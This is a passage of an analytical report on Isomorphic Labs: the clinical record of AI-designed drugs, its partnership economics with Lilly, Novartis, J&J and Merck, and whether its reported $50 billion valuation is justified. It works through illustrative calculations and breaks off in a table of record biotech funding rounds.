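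Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to skip the larger phase 2b trial that would normally come next. Its phase 3 trial will give 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. The main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines in a year, according to McTiernan's *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (2026). Insilico announced the first patient's dose on 9 September 2026, calling the trial a world first for generative AI in its headline.

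Insilico Medicine expects the first results of its Phase III trial by December 2029 and possible approval by September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). The company identified the drug's target at the end of 2019, so getting from target to approval would take nearly 11 years even if nothing went wrong. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work before trials, but that later stages move at the usual pace.

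### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is much closer to the market. It treats plaque psoriasis, in which an overactive immune system causes scaly patches on the skin, by blocking TYK2, an enzyme that relays immune signals. Nimbus, an American company that Schrödinger helped to found, developed the molecule, and Takeda bought it for $4 billion up front (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*).

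Bristol Myers Squibb launched another TYK2 blocker, Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), in 2022. Takeda therefore had good reason to expect that zasocitinib would work, but didn't know whether it would work better. The company compared the two drugs directly in a phase 3 trial called LATITUDE Atlas. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). That is about one extra patient with clear skin for every four or five treated.

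pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives slightly different figures, 35% and 14%, and reports that patients tolerated the drugs about equally well. The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review, with a decision due in mid-March 2027.

Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the difference to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long it suppresses the immune signal IL-23. If she is right, chemists more than doubled the share of patients with clear skin by improving the molecule, without finding a new target. This is the best clinical evidence that careful computational design can help patients, though it is only one drug, and it gets attention because it succeeded.

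Schrödinger had a much worse result with one of its own drugs, SGR-2921. It halted the blood cancer treatment in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

### Programmes that companies dropped

By the end of 2023, AI-discovered drugs had disappointed in trials for eczema, schizophrenia and cancer, as MedCity News (2023) reported. The eczema drug, BenevolentAI's BEN-2293, was an ointment that acts on a target the company had chosen with AI. Patients tolerated it well, but it did not relieve their itching or inflammation better than a placebo.

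Exscientia stopped work on its cancer drug EXS-21546 in 2023. The drug blocked the A2A receptor, which tumours can use to hold back immune cells. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of failures in the field, attributes the decision to a competitor's data, which suggested that the approach had limited effect. Even an excellent molecule would not have helped if blocking the receptor does little for patients.

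Recursion, based in Utah, photographs huge numbers of cells and uses AI to spot compounds that make diseased cells look healthy. It used this method to match an existing compound, REC-994, to a disease that causes clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. The same review reports that the drug showed limited efficacy in patients. AI did not design the compound, so the result is evidence about Recursion's way of matching drugs to diseases, not about molecular design. Recursion has since absorbed Exscientia in a merger that Dubach values at $688 million.

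### Whether molecule design is the bottleneck

These cases fit a common criticism that AI drug design improves a part of the process that was not causing most of the failures. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the criticism by what each trial phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. If AI produced better molecules but chose targets no better than people do, its drugs would do unusually well in phase 1 and about average in phase 2, as they have so far.

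The benefit of better molecular design depends on why drugs fail in phase 2. If 29 of every 100 drugs succeed there and bad targets cause 80% of the 71 failures, perfect molecules could rescue at most 14 more drugs, raising the success rate to 43%. If bad targets cause only half of the failures, the rate could rise to at most about 65%. Nobody knows the real split, partly because a single failed trial often can't show whether the target or the molecule caused the failure.

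For example, a drug might have to block 90% of an enzyme to help, but cause side effects in the heart at any dose that blocks more than half. The trial would fail, and the company might conclude that the enzyme was a bad target. A more selective molecule could be given at a higher dose and might succeed. Zasocitinib's advantage over Sotyktu suggests that such differences can matter, even for a target that already has an approved drug. If some phase 2 failures came from drugs that never acted strongly enough, the phase 2 record understates what better molecules could do.

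Another reply is that better design makes new targets available. Biologists knew for decades that mutations in a protein called KRAS drive many cancers, but its surface seemed too smooth to hold a drug. In 2013 chemists found a hidden pocket in one mutant form, and the FDA approved the first drug to use it, sotorasib, in 2021. Better target selection alone would not have produced that drug, because chemists also needed a molecule that fit the pocket. Dubach argues that IsoDDE might open up more such targets, because it can predict how a protein changes shape around a drug and find hidden pockets, but calls the idea "plausible but unproven".

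KRAS also shows the limits of the reply. Sotorasib shrinks tumours in some patients, but the cancer usually becomes resistant, often within a year. Biologists had unusually strong evidence that KRAS mattered before anyone could drug it. Many other undrugged targets have much less, so a company that goes after them may fail more often in phase 2. It could still be right to try, because a first drug for an important target can be worth far more than a slightly better version of an old one.

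The critics are probably right about the average AI-designed drug so far, but the defenders have a good case for targets that biologists know to block and chemists have not been able to block safely. A company that designs molecules well would gain most by choosing those targets. Isomorphic has not said which targets it has chosen.

### How far the record applies to Isomorphic

The companies with the best-known failures worked quite differently from Isomorphic. Recursion started from images of cells and BenevolentAI from a search for new targets, whereas Isomorphic's main published strength is predicting how a molecule fits a protein and how tightly it binds. Insilico also designs molecules, but much of its claim for rentosertib concerns the choice of TNIK as the target. If the drug's phase 3 trial fails because TNIK is a poor target, that will be only weak evidence against Isomorphic.

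Schrödinger's methods are the closest comparison. Like IsoDDE, its software estimates binding affinity, and in Isomorphic's own tests IsoDDE matched or beat Schrödinger's software. Zasocitinib is also an immunology drug, and Isomorphic works in immunology and cancer. If the FDA approves zasocitinib, Isomorphic's investors can reasonably take some encouragement, because the company would need only to repeat what Nimbus did, with faster tools and on more targets. But SGR-2921, a cancer drug, also came from Schrödinger.

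The published success rates also reflect old technology, so newer drugs may do better. Every drug that Jayatunga and colleagues counted entered trials before AlphaFold 3 appeared in 2024, and most of their designers had much weaker models than Isomorphic has now. But Isomorphic may choose harder targets than those designers did, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts cancer drugs' chance of passing all three phases at under 5%.

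Until trials show otherwise, it is reasonable to expect Isomorphic's drugs to pass phase 1 more often than average and phase 2 about as often as other companies' drugs. If 20 entered trials, 1.6 would be approved at the average rate of 7.9%, and 2.6 at the improved rate of 13.2%. Those rates are for drugs of all kinds, so a portfolio weighted towards cancer might produce fewer approvals.

Isomorphic's first trial will not settle much. If it is a cancer trial, doctors may see some tumours shrink, but that result in a few patients cannot show that the drug helps people live longer.

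## What Isomorphic earns from its drug-company partners

Four large drug companies have agreed to work with Isomorphic on new molecules, and they can test its designs in the laboratory years before a trial produces results. Eli Lilly and Novartis signed first. Johnson & Johnson followed, then Merck (known as MSD outside the United States and Canada) two days after the Series C. Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay a combined $82.5 million upfront, which is less than 3% of what their two deals could bring in and about 1% of what Isomorphic has raised from investors.

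### How a discovery partnership pays

In a typical discovery partnership, the drug company chooses a target and the design company looks for a molecule that acts on it. The design company gets a fee on signing, which it normally keeps even if the work fails. The drug company may also pay some of the research costs as they arise. It makes milestone payments if a drug gets far enough, for example when the first patient takes it, a regulator approves it, or annual sales pass an agreed level. After launch, the design company collects royalties, a percentage of sales.

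Ownership usually moves towards the drug company as the work advances. The design company keeps its software throughout, and the contract sets out who owns the molecules during the research. Once the drug company picks a candidate to develop, it normally acquires the patents or an exclusive licence to them. It then pays for the trials and decides whether to continue. It can drop a good drug because its strategy has changed, and some contracts then let the design company take the molecule back.

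Isomorphic has not published its contracts, so outsiders don't know who holds the patents at each stage. The division of work suggests that the partners take control early. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said that Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory experiments and advances the programmes, while Isomorphic makes the predictions and designs. In the newest deal, Merck is responsible for animal testing, human trials, manufacturing and sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026).

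### The agreements so far

| Partner | Date | Scope | Upfront | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Small molecules, multiple targets | $45 million | Up to $1.7 billion |
| Novartis | January 2024 | Small molecules, three targets | $37.5 million | Up to $1.2 billion |
| Novartis, expanded | February 2025 | Up to three more programmes | Same terms as before | Same terms as before |
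| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Small molecules and biologics, multiple targets | Not public | Not public |
| Merck | November 2026 | Small molecules, one cancer target | Not public | Not public |

Isomorphic Labs (2024) called the Lilly agreement its first pharmaceutical partnership. Novartis also pays "select research costs" and would owe royalties ranging from a mid-single-digit to a low double-digit percentage of net sales, according to *Isomorphic Labs Announces Strategic Multi-Target Research Collaboration with Novartis* (2024) by Goodwin, the law firm that advised Isomorphic on the Novartis deal.

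The upfront fees and maximum milestones from Lilly and Novartis total $2.98 billion, of which the fees are 2.8%. When Isomorphic Labs (2024) announced the two deals, it said they could be worth "nearly $3 billion" before royalties. Two years later, pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt* said the two companies had "together pledged almost $3 billion". That overstates their commitment, because they will owe most of the money only if several drugs succeed.

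The value of the Novartis expansion is unclear. Isomorphic Labs (2025) said the expansion would add as many as three programmes "on the same financial terms as the original agreement". If those terms include the upfront fee and Novartis adds all three programmes, Isomorphic could receive another $37.5 million at once and up to $1.2 billion later. But the phrase could mean only that the new programmes follow the same milestone schedule.

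Merck's agreement also gives Isomorphic an option to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. Suppose Isomorphic pays $50 million of a $200 million trial to raise its royalty from 8% to 12%. If the drug then sold $1 billion a year, the extra royalty would be $40 million a year, and Isomorphic would recover its $50 million in 15 months. If the drug failed, Isomorphic would lose the $50 million. It now has enough cash to take that risk.

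### What the milestones are worth

Isomorphic has no drug in human trials, so it can't yet have earned any milestone payment that depends on such trials. Partners may have paid smaller sums for laboratory progress, but Isomorphic has not reported any. Its partnerships page, *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations*, describes the scope of the four collaborations but lists no milestones reached.

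Split evenly, Novartis's $1.2 billion would come to $400 million for each of the original three targets. The actual payment schedule is private, so the table uses an invented one. It assumes that half of the targets produce a drug that enters trials, and that half of the approved drugs reach their sales goals. For the stages between, it uses the average success rates for all drugs: 52.5% in phase 1, 29% in phase 2, and 52% for phase 3 and the regulator's review together.

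| Event | Payment ($ million) | Chance | Average value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 begins | 15 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Phase 2 begins | 25 | 26% | 6.6 |
| Phase 3 begins | 50 | 7.6% | 3.8 |
| Approval | 110 | 4.0% | 4.4 |
| Sales targets | 200 | 2.0% | 4.0 |
| All events | 400 | | About 26 |

On these assumptions, a deal with a headline value of $400 million pays about $26 million on average, or 6.5% of the maximum. The same proportion of the $2.9 billion in the Lilly and Novartis deals would be about $190 million. Its value today would be lower, because much of the money would arrive many years from now. At the 11% annual return that Sertkaya and colleagues used, a dollar due in ten years is worth 35 cents today.

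Better drugs would raise the average value per target. If 88% of them passed phase 1, as in the count by Jayatunga and colleagues, and nothing else changed, the average would rise from $26 million to $39 million.

Royalties could be worth more than the milestones. Drug companies usually pay them in tiers, like income tax. If the rate were 5% on the first $500 million of annual sales, 8% on the next $500 million and 11% on the rest, a drug selling $2 billion a year would earn Isomorphic $175 million a year. A given target has a 4% chance of leading to an approved drug, so the average is $7 million a year per target. Over ten years of sales that is $70 million, compared with $26 million from milestones, though royalties start later. Almost all of the value of these partnerships therefore depends on whether one or two drugs become big sellers.

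### How strong an endorsement the deals are

The partners know things about Isomorphic that the public does not, because they choose the targets, see the designs and can measure whether a molecule does what IsoDDE predicted. Novartis expanded its collaboration with Isomorphic after about a year. Novartis's Fiona Marshall said that the teams had explored "new chemical spaces" that traditional methods could not reach. She has a reason to praise her own company's deal, but Novartis did not have to expand it. The expansion is probably the best outside evidence that IsoDDE is useful to working chemists.

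The Novartis expansion would be stronger evidence if Novartis had committed more, since "up to three" programmes could turn out to be one. Isomorphic has reported no similar expansion by Lilly, which signed at the same time. Lilly may be satisfied with the targets it already has, or it may be disappointed.

The sums are also small for companies of this size. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Robinson, 2026, *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*). That is about $92 million a day, more than Lilly and Novartis together agreed to pay Isomorphic upfront. A research chief at such a company can approve a deal like this without being at all sure it will work.

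Merck is using several partners in this way. It has announced a multi-target agreement with Protillion Biosciences, another AI drug-design company, and is working with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, on AI and clinical data. pharmaphorum's *MSD and Mayo Clinic team up on AI drug discovery* also mentions a $349 million agreement with a Canadian partner. Keytruda's patents are due to expire, so Merck has good reason to try several suppliers at once, and its choice of Isomorphic doesn't mean it thinks the others are worse.

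Besides cash, Merck will supply selected proprietary datasets for IsoDDE to use. Large drug companies are reluctant to share such data. Isomorphic hasn't said whether the contract lets it keep what its models learn from the datasets. If it does, they could be worth more than the fee. Merck's data will also make a success harder to interpret, because outsiders won't know whether IsoDDE would have found the molecule without it.

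Rebecca Paul, who works on medicinal drug design at Isomorphic, said that excellent scientists had spent ten years or more on some of the targets. A partner risks very little by handing over a target its own chemists have given up on. But if Isomorphic produced a drug for it, that would be more impressive than a drug for an easy target, and a failure would be easier to excuse.

So far, the partners have kept their assessment of the results private. A partner's decision to start a human trial would be much better evidence than another signed deal, because the partner would be spending its own money on a particular molecule and publicly backing it.

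### Revenue, losses and staff

Isomorphic Labs Limited, the British company, files annual accounts at Companies House. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024). The 2024 headcount comes from Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, which summarises that year's accounts.

| Year | Research spending | Loss after tax | Employees |
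|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £12 million | £17 million | 43 |
| 2023 | £49 million | £60 million | 71 |
| 2024 | Not available | About £72 million (calculated) | 125 |

The company reported no turnover for 2023, but it did report $583,000 of operating income from the Lilly and Novartis deals, which it signed late that year. Accountants generally spread an upfront fee over the years of work it pays for, so the $82.5 million should appear in the accounts gradually. Some of it may be among the £91 million of liabilities at the end of 2024, since a fee received for work not yet done is recorded as a liability.

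The 2024 loss is an estimate. Isomorphic's immediate parent, an American company owned by Alphabet, put in £182 million in August 2024, but net assets rose by only £110.5 million over the year. If no other new capital came in, the company lost roughly the difference, £71.5 million, or about $97 million at $1.35 to the pound. On the same basis, the 2023 loss was $81 million, so the upfront fees from Lilly and Novartis would have covered about one year of losses at that level.

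The company has grown a lot since. It had about 90 staff in January 2024, according to Endpoints News' *Alphabet's Isomorphic inks first pharma deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis*. By May 2026 it had more than 350 across all offices, according to *Isomorphic Labs' $2.1B Series B Boosts AI Drug Pipeline Toward 2026 Trials* from Rallies, a stock-market news site that is not the most reliable source. The accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026, but the press doesn't seem to have reported their figures yet.

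The British accounts may also leave out part of the business, because other companies in the group may run Isomorphic's offices in Switzerland and the United States. Endole lists a single shareholder for the British company, so Thrive and the later investors may hold their shares in a parent company, which may also hold some of their money. But the listing could predate the first outside funding round.

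### How long the money could last

Dividing the $7.7 billion Isomorphic has raised by its annual loss gives a first estimate of how long the money could last, but the result depends almost entirely on which loss figure one uses.

| Assumed annual loss | Amount | Time until $7.7 billion runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Same as 2024 | $97 million | 80 years |
| 2024 loss per employee, with 350 staff | $270 million | 28 years |
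| 2023 loss per employee, with 350 staff | $400 million | 19 years |
| A round figure for much faster growth | $1 billion | 7.7 years |
| $300 million in the first year, doubling every year | Rising to $4.8 billion | Under 5 years |

A company that raises $5 billion probably plans to spend far more than $97 million a year, so the first row mainly shows how much Isomorphic intends to grow. The second and third rows are better guesses at its recent spending, though they assume costs rise in line with staff. The spending rates in the last two rows are invented, but they are plausible for a company building global infrastructure and preparing for trials.

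All of these estimates start with too much money, because Isomorphic has already spent some of the first two rounds. They also treat the loss as cash spent, though the two differ somewhat. Shares given to staff add to the loss without using cash, while new laboratories and computers use cash long before their full cost appears in the loss. If Alphabet has been supplying computing or research cheaply, past losses understate what the work costs. If investors are paying in instalments, part of the $7.7 billion hasn't arrived.

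Interest on $7 billion could alone have covered Isomorphic's recent costs. At an assumed 4% a year, it would come to $280 million, nearly three times the estimated loss for 2024.

A drug that entered trials in 2027 might reach approval in 2037. Ignoring interest, Isomorphic could last until then without raising more money only if it kept its average loss below $770 million a year, eight times the 2024 estimate. The Lilly and Novartis milestones might bring in $190 million on average, which would cover about three months of losses at that rate.

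## The reported $50 billion valuation

The milestones in the Lilly and Novartis deals might bring Isomorphic about $190 million on average, or 0.4% of the $50 billion valuation that investors reportedly gave the company in November. Almost all of that valuation must therefore depend on drugs that nobody has tested in people, or that the company has not yet started to design.

### Where the figure comes from

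All published mentions of $50 billion appear to come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. In October they gave a range of $40 billion to $50 billion. *Alphabet’s biolab in funding talks at $40B valuation* (Gonzalez, 2026) gave $40 billion as the valuation, while *估值至少达400亿美元！Alphabet旗下AI 药物研发公司Isomorphic Labs正就融资进行谈判* (董), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gave it as a minimum. In November Bloomberg's sources narrowed the range to about $50 billion.

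Nobody has publicly confirmed the $50 billion figure since it was reported. Isomorphic declined to disclose its valuation when it announced the round, according to a Reuters report cited by MoveTheNeedle.news. *50亿美元！AI制药最大单笔融资诞生* (王, 2026), published two days later, cites only earlier press reports for the figure, so it adds no new evidence.

Isomorphic kept its earlier valuations private too. GZERO Media's *Meet Isomorphic Labs, the Google spinoff that aims to cure you* says the company gave none for its first outside round in March 2025. 董 reports that at the Series B, Hassabis would not reveal the valuation or the size of Alphabet's stake. The same article says Alphabet reportedly supplied a large part of the money, which fits the estimate from Alphabet's accounts.

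Outsiders can't tell how fast the valuation has risen because they don't know what it was at the Series B in May. If the Series B investors bought 10% of the company for their $2.1 billion, it was worth $21 billion after that round. A Series C at $45 billion before the new money would then have more than doubled the share price in six months. The company published little new evidence about its technology in that time, apart from the "Target D" comparison.

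A British company has to report the price of newly issued shares to Companies House, and journalists often use that price to work out a start-up's valuation. This may not work for Isomorphic, because the outside investors may hold their shares in a parent company.

### What $5 billion buys

The table shows the investors' share of the company on either reading of the reported valuation.

| Reported valuation | Share bought if post-money | Share bought if pre-money |
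|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| $50 billion | 10% | 9.1% |

Dina wrote that the round would put the valuation at about $50 billion. That sounds more like a post-money figure, but journalists don't always distinguish between pre-money and post-money valuations. If the figure is post-money, the company was valued at $45 billion before the investment, and if it is pre-money, the company was valued at $55 billion afterwards. The difference matters to shareholders, but it is small compared with the uncertainty about what the company is worth.

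### What the new investors need

Venture funds typically have about ten years to sell their holdings and return the money to their clients. If Isomorphic were worth $150 billion after ten years, the Series C investors would triple their money, a return of 11.6% a year. Venture investors usually want more than that from a risky company. For a return of 25% a year, Isomorphic would have to be worth about $466 billion by then.

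Both targets rise if Isomorphic sells more shares. Suppose it holds three more rounds and sells 10% of the company in each. An investor who doesn't take part ends up with 72.9% of the original stake (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The company would then have to be worth $206 billion for the investor to triple their money, and $639 billion for them to earn 25% a year.

A fund's 25% target is higher than the average return it expects, because many of its investments fail. If an investor thought Isomorphic had a 40% chance of being worth $466 billion in ten years and a 60% chance of being worth nothing, the average outcome would be $186 billion, a return of about 14% a year before dilution.

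The investors also need someone to sell to. According to Quartz, Hassabis told Bloomberg in May that a full separation from Alphabet was "definitely one of the options". A separate Isomorphic could list on a stock market, where the funds could sell their shares gradually. Alphabet could instead buy them out, but it could bargain hard because it has more time than a fund that is about to close.

Separation could also weaken the company that the investors are trying to sell. Isomorphic would have to negotiate for DeepMind's research as an outsider, and its chief executive holds senior posts at Alphabet. (Sources disagree about which ones. 董 reports that Hassabis moved in August from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman and became Alphabet's chief scientist, whereas Dina wrote in November that he still runs DeepMind.)

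### A risk-adjusted valuation

Analysts usually value an unfinished drug by multiplying what it would be worth at launch by its chance of getting there. They then reduce the result because the money is years away. For a group of similar drugs, the formula is:

value today = programmes × chance of approval × value at launch ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

The discount rate is the annual return investors could expect from other investments of similar risk. It can be much lower than 25% here because the chance of approval already accounts for the drugs that fail.

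Isomorphic has published nothing that would allow a real valuation, so these inputs are only illustrative. If each approved drug is worth $5 billion at launch, launch is nine years away and the discount rate is 12%, each drug is worth 5 ÷ 1.12^9, or $1.8 billion, today. Isomorphic would need about 28 approved drugs to be worth $50 billion, before subtracting the cost of trials.

Five billion dollars is a lot for one drug. To be worth $5 billion at launch, at the same discount rate, a drug has to earn about $885 million a year after tax for ten years. Takeda paid $4 billion up front for zasocitinib, which had already done well in phase 2.

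At the historical approval rate of 7.9%, a company has to put about 350 drugs into trials to get 28 approvals. At the same rate, 20 drugs would produce 1.6 approvals on average, which would be worth $2.8 billion today. Even that estimate is generous, because some of Isomorphic's programmes will probably fail before they reach trials.

The next table changes one input at a time, and then makes all the favourable changes together.

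| Change | Value of 20 programmes ($ billion) | Programmes needed for $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 351 |
| Approval rate of 5%, roughly that of cancer drugs | 1.8 | 555 |
| Approval rate of 13.2% | 4.8 | 210 |
| $10 billion per approved drug | 5.7 | 176 |
| Six years to launch | 4.0 | 250 |
| Discount rate of 8% | 4.0 | 253 |
| All four favourable changes | 16.6 | 60 |

The value per drug and the approval rate matter more than the other two inputs. Either cutting three years from the timetable or cutting the discount rate by a third adds only about 40%. All four favourable changes together give only a third of the reported valuation. If regulators approved all 20 drugs, at $5 billion each, the discounted total would be $36 billion. The investors must therefore expect either far more than 20 programmes or a few drugs worth much more than $5 billion.

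A few such drugs exist, including Merck's Keytruda. A drug worth $80 billion at launch, an invented but not impossible figure, would be worth $29 billion today if it were certain to succeed. With a 7.9% chance of approval, it would be worth $2.3 billion, almost as much as the 20 ordinary programmes together. Venture investors care a great deal about such outcomes, but nothing in the public record suggests that Isomorphic has a drug of this kind.

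Delays would also reduce the company's value. At a 12% discount rate, pushing every launch back by a year lowers the value by 10.7%, which on $50 billion is $5.4 billion, more than the whole Series C. Isomorphic's first clinical trial has already slipped past the end of 2025, though Quartz reports that Hassabis told Bloomberg he "misspoke" about that date and had meant preclinical trials. If so, investors with access to the company's real plans may have allowed for the later start.

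Three other adjustments depend on facts that Isomorphic has not disclosed:

- **Cash.** If the company holds $7 billion, investors are paying $43 billion for everything else, and the number of approved drugs needed falls from 28 to 24.
- **Trial costs.** Suppose the cost of developing each approved drug, including failures, falls on average five years from now. At Sertkaya and colleagues' $516 million, the company needs 33 approved drugs instead of 28. At Deloitte's $2.67 billion, costs use up most of each drug's value and it needs 174.
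- **Ownership.** A partner pays for the trials of its own drugs but keeps most of the profit. A royalty of $175 million a year for ten years is worth about $1 billion at launch, a fifth of the value assumed above. If partners own half of the 20 programmes, the total falls from $2.8 billion to $1.7 billion.

The answer ranges from 33 to 174 drugs depending on the cost estimate alone, so this method can't establish what Isomorphic is worth. It does show that the current programmes cannot justify the valuation unless they are extraordinarily good.

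### The case for pricing a platform

Investors may be paying mostly for drugs that Isomorphic has not yet started developing. Galen Growth, a research firm that follows health technology companies, made this argument after the Series B. Traditionally, the drug industry's scarce asset was a promising compound with a patent. If AI design works well enough, the scarce asset could become the system that repeatedly produces such compounds. Its owner would then resemble a supplier on which the whole industry depends more than an ordinary biotech company.

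王 says the appeal is lower costs. Drug companies spend heavily on experiments that lead nowhere, so they should pay well for software that identifies which ones to skip. Isomorphic can also use the same engine for every new target, and laboratory results from one programme may improve its predictions for the next.

To adapt the illustration to a platform, suppose that Isomorphic starts developing a new batch of drugs every year, forever, beginning next year, and that each batch is worth $6 billion when it starts. At a 12% discount rate, the series is worth $6 billion ÷ 0.12, or $50 billion. Under the original assumptions, each batch would have to produce 3.3 approved drugs, which would require about 42 drugs to enter trials.

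Those numbers are high but not absurd. In January, Hassabis spoke of dozens of drugs a year, and 3.3 approvals would be about 7% of the FDA's total for 2024. But few large drug companies average more than two a year, and Isomorphic is growing much more slowly than these numbers would require. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, counted 17 active programmes in May, in cancer, immunology and heart disease. If the November figure of more than 20 uses the same definition, Isomorphic had a net gain of at least four in six months. Many of those programmes may never reach trials.

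A better argument for the price is that the programmes all rely on the same engine, IsoDDE, and so will tend to succeed or fail together. An average success rate doesn't reflect this. Suppose Isomorphic is worth $250 billion today if IsoDDE turns out to be a far better way to design drugs, and $5 billion if it doesn't. An investor who puts the chance of the good outcome at 18% should be willing to pay about $50 billion, even though they would expect to lose money on such a bet about four times out of five.

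By the same arithmetic, the good outcome in this example, $250 billion, would require about 17 approved drugs a year, a third of the number the FDA approved in 2024. An 18% chance of that seems too high for a company that has not yet tested a drug in people. Still, this reasoning explains why investors could accept a price that its current programmes don't support. It also means that the first convincing results in patients could change the valuation by far more than the value of one drug, because they would be evidence about all the others.

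### The case against

The platform argument works only if Isomorphic stays ahead of its rivals. In the example where yearly batches continue forever, about a third of the $50 billion comes from batches that start more than ten years from now. If rivals caught up after five years and competition removed the profit from later batches, the company would be worth $21.6 billion.

Buntz argued in May that keeping IsoDDE secret gives the company a lasting defence against competitors. By then, free models had roughly matched AlphaFold 3 at fitting small molecules into proteins, but IsoDDE had already improved on AlphaFold 3. Free models have since narrowed IsoDDE's lead on antibodies. Dina noted that OpenAI also released a model for the life sciences this year. Isomorphic can improve its engine too, but it will have to keep spending to maintain its lead.

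Drug companies may not let Isomorphic keep most of the benefit of IsoDDE, even if it remains the best engine. Galen Growth points out that they are reluctant to keep paying high prices for tools that could soon become commonplace. It compares AI design with cloud computing, which many businesses adopted to run their software more cheaply before finding that they depended on a few suppliers. Drug companies have seen this happen to others, so the more useful IsoDDE becomes, the harder they are likely to bargain over who owns the data and the molecules.

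This is why Isomorphic wants its own drugs as well as partners. A company that owns a drug keeps the profit from it, whereas a company that sells software has to compete on price every time a contract ends. But owning drugs means paying for trials and risking their failure, which makes the company look more like the ordinary biotech business in the first calculation.

Dubach cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could create $60 billion to $110 billion a year in economic value in drugs and medical products. At a 12% discount rate, Isomorphic would need to earn $6 billion a year forever, starting next year, to be worth $50 billion. That is 5% to 10% of McKinsey's estimate. If the profits started in ten years instead, they would have to be $16.6 billion a year, or 15% to 28% of the estimate. Much of the value that AI creates will go to drug companies, patients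 and other software firms, so one supplier would find it hard to keep such a large share.

The platform could also work as software and still fail as a business if the critics are right that badly chosen targets cause most trial failures.

On the public evidence, the reported $50 billion valuation looks too high. Only the platform case comes near it, and that case depends on a level of output that Isomorphic has not begun to demonstrate. An investor with private laboratory data might reasonably find that case convincing.

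### How the price compares with other companies

Investors have valued other AI drug companies at far less. Exscientia raised more than $600 million before it went public in 2021, according to the finance news site BeBeez, and Recursion later bought it for $688 million. Isomorphic's reported $50 billion valuation is about 73 times that price.

The companies still publicly traded are also worth much less. At the end of 2025, Recursion was worth roughly $2 billion and Schrödinger a little over $1 billion. Share prices in this field swing widely and these figures are a year old, but Recursion's value would have had to rise about 25-fold to match Isomorphic's reported valuation. The gap between Isomorphic and Schrödinger is harder to justify, because Schrödinger's software helped chemists design zasocitinib and IsoDDE's published lead over that software is modest.

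Isomorphic has advantages that neither company has, including much more cash, a parent as rich as Alphabet and a clear published lead at predicting how unfamiliar small molecules fit into proteins. These justify a higher price, but it is much less clear that they justify one dozens of times higher.

Part of the gap may come from how prices are set. Investors who think a listed company is overpriced can sell its shares, or borrow shares to bet on a fall. In a private round, people who think the price is too high stay away. A handful of enthusiastic investors can therefore set the price, and the sceptics have no effect as long as the round fills. Listed companies also have to publish accounts every few months, so bad news affects their share prices sooner.

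Eluri (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, reported that biopharma investors now say they want companies with drugs in trials and will no longer fund anything labeled AI. Isomorphic's backers seem to have judged the company by a different standard.

Isomorphic's reported $50 billion valuation is about a fifth of what Merck, which sells Keytruda and many other medicines, was worth at the end of 2025 (roughly $260 billion). For the Series C investors to earn 25% a year for ten years, Isomorphic would have to become nearly as valuable as Johnson & Johnson was at the end of 2025 (about $500 billion), even if their stake were never diluted.

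### What all the shares would fetch

Even if the new investors judged the company correctly, the $50 billion figure is probably also higher than the total value of its shares, because the investors may have bought preferred shares, as Alder's investors did. An example on Isomorphic's scale shows how large the difference could be.

Suppose the new investors paid $5 billion for 10% of the company, and only they can choose to get their money back first instead of taking a share of the sale price. Suppose also that someone will eventually buy Isomorphic for either $10 billion or $70 billion, with equal chances.

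| Sale price | New investors' 10% with the right | The same 10% without it | Everyone else's 90%, if the new investors have the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| $70 billion | $7 billion | $7 billion | $63 billion |
| Average | $6 billion | $4 billion | $34 billion |

On average, the new investors get $6 billion, so paying $5 billion makes sense. At the same ratio of price to average payout, a tenth of the company without the right would be worth $3.3 billion, and the whole company $33 billion. The press would still report a valuation of $50 billion.

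The right matters most when the range of possible outcomes is wide, as it is for a company with no drug in trials. It matters less if the company does well, because investors normally convert their shares to ordinary ones when it lists on the stock market. Staff who own ordinary shares have the most reason to care, because in this example a sale at $10 billion would give them 11 cents for every dollar their shares were worth at the headline valuation.

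A drug company that wanted IsoDDE for itself might, however, pay more per share than Greenoaks and Sequoia did. The new investors bought a small stake that gives them no control, and a buyer of a whole company usually pays extra for control. The drug company would first have to persuade Alphabet to sell.

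## The round beside biotech's largest deals and the AI market of November 2026

Isomorphic's November 2026 round was the largest ever raised by a private biotech company. The previous record was set nearly five years earlier by Altos Labs, an American company that studies how to make old cells behave like young ones.

### The largest private rounds

| Company | Date | Amount | Stage at the time |
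|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs, Series C | November 2026 | $5 billion | Preclinical |
| Altos Labs | January 2022 | $3 billion | Early research |
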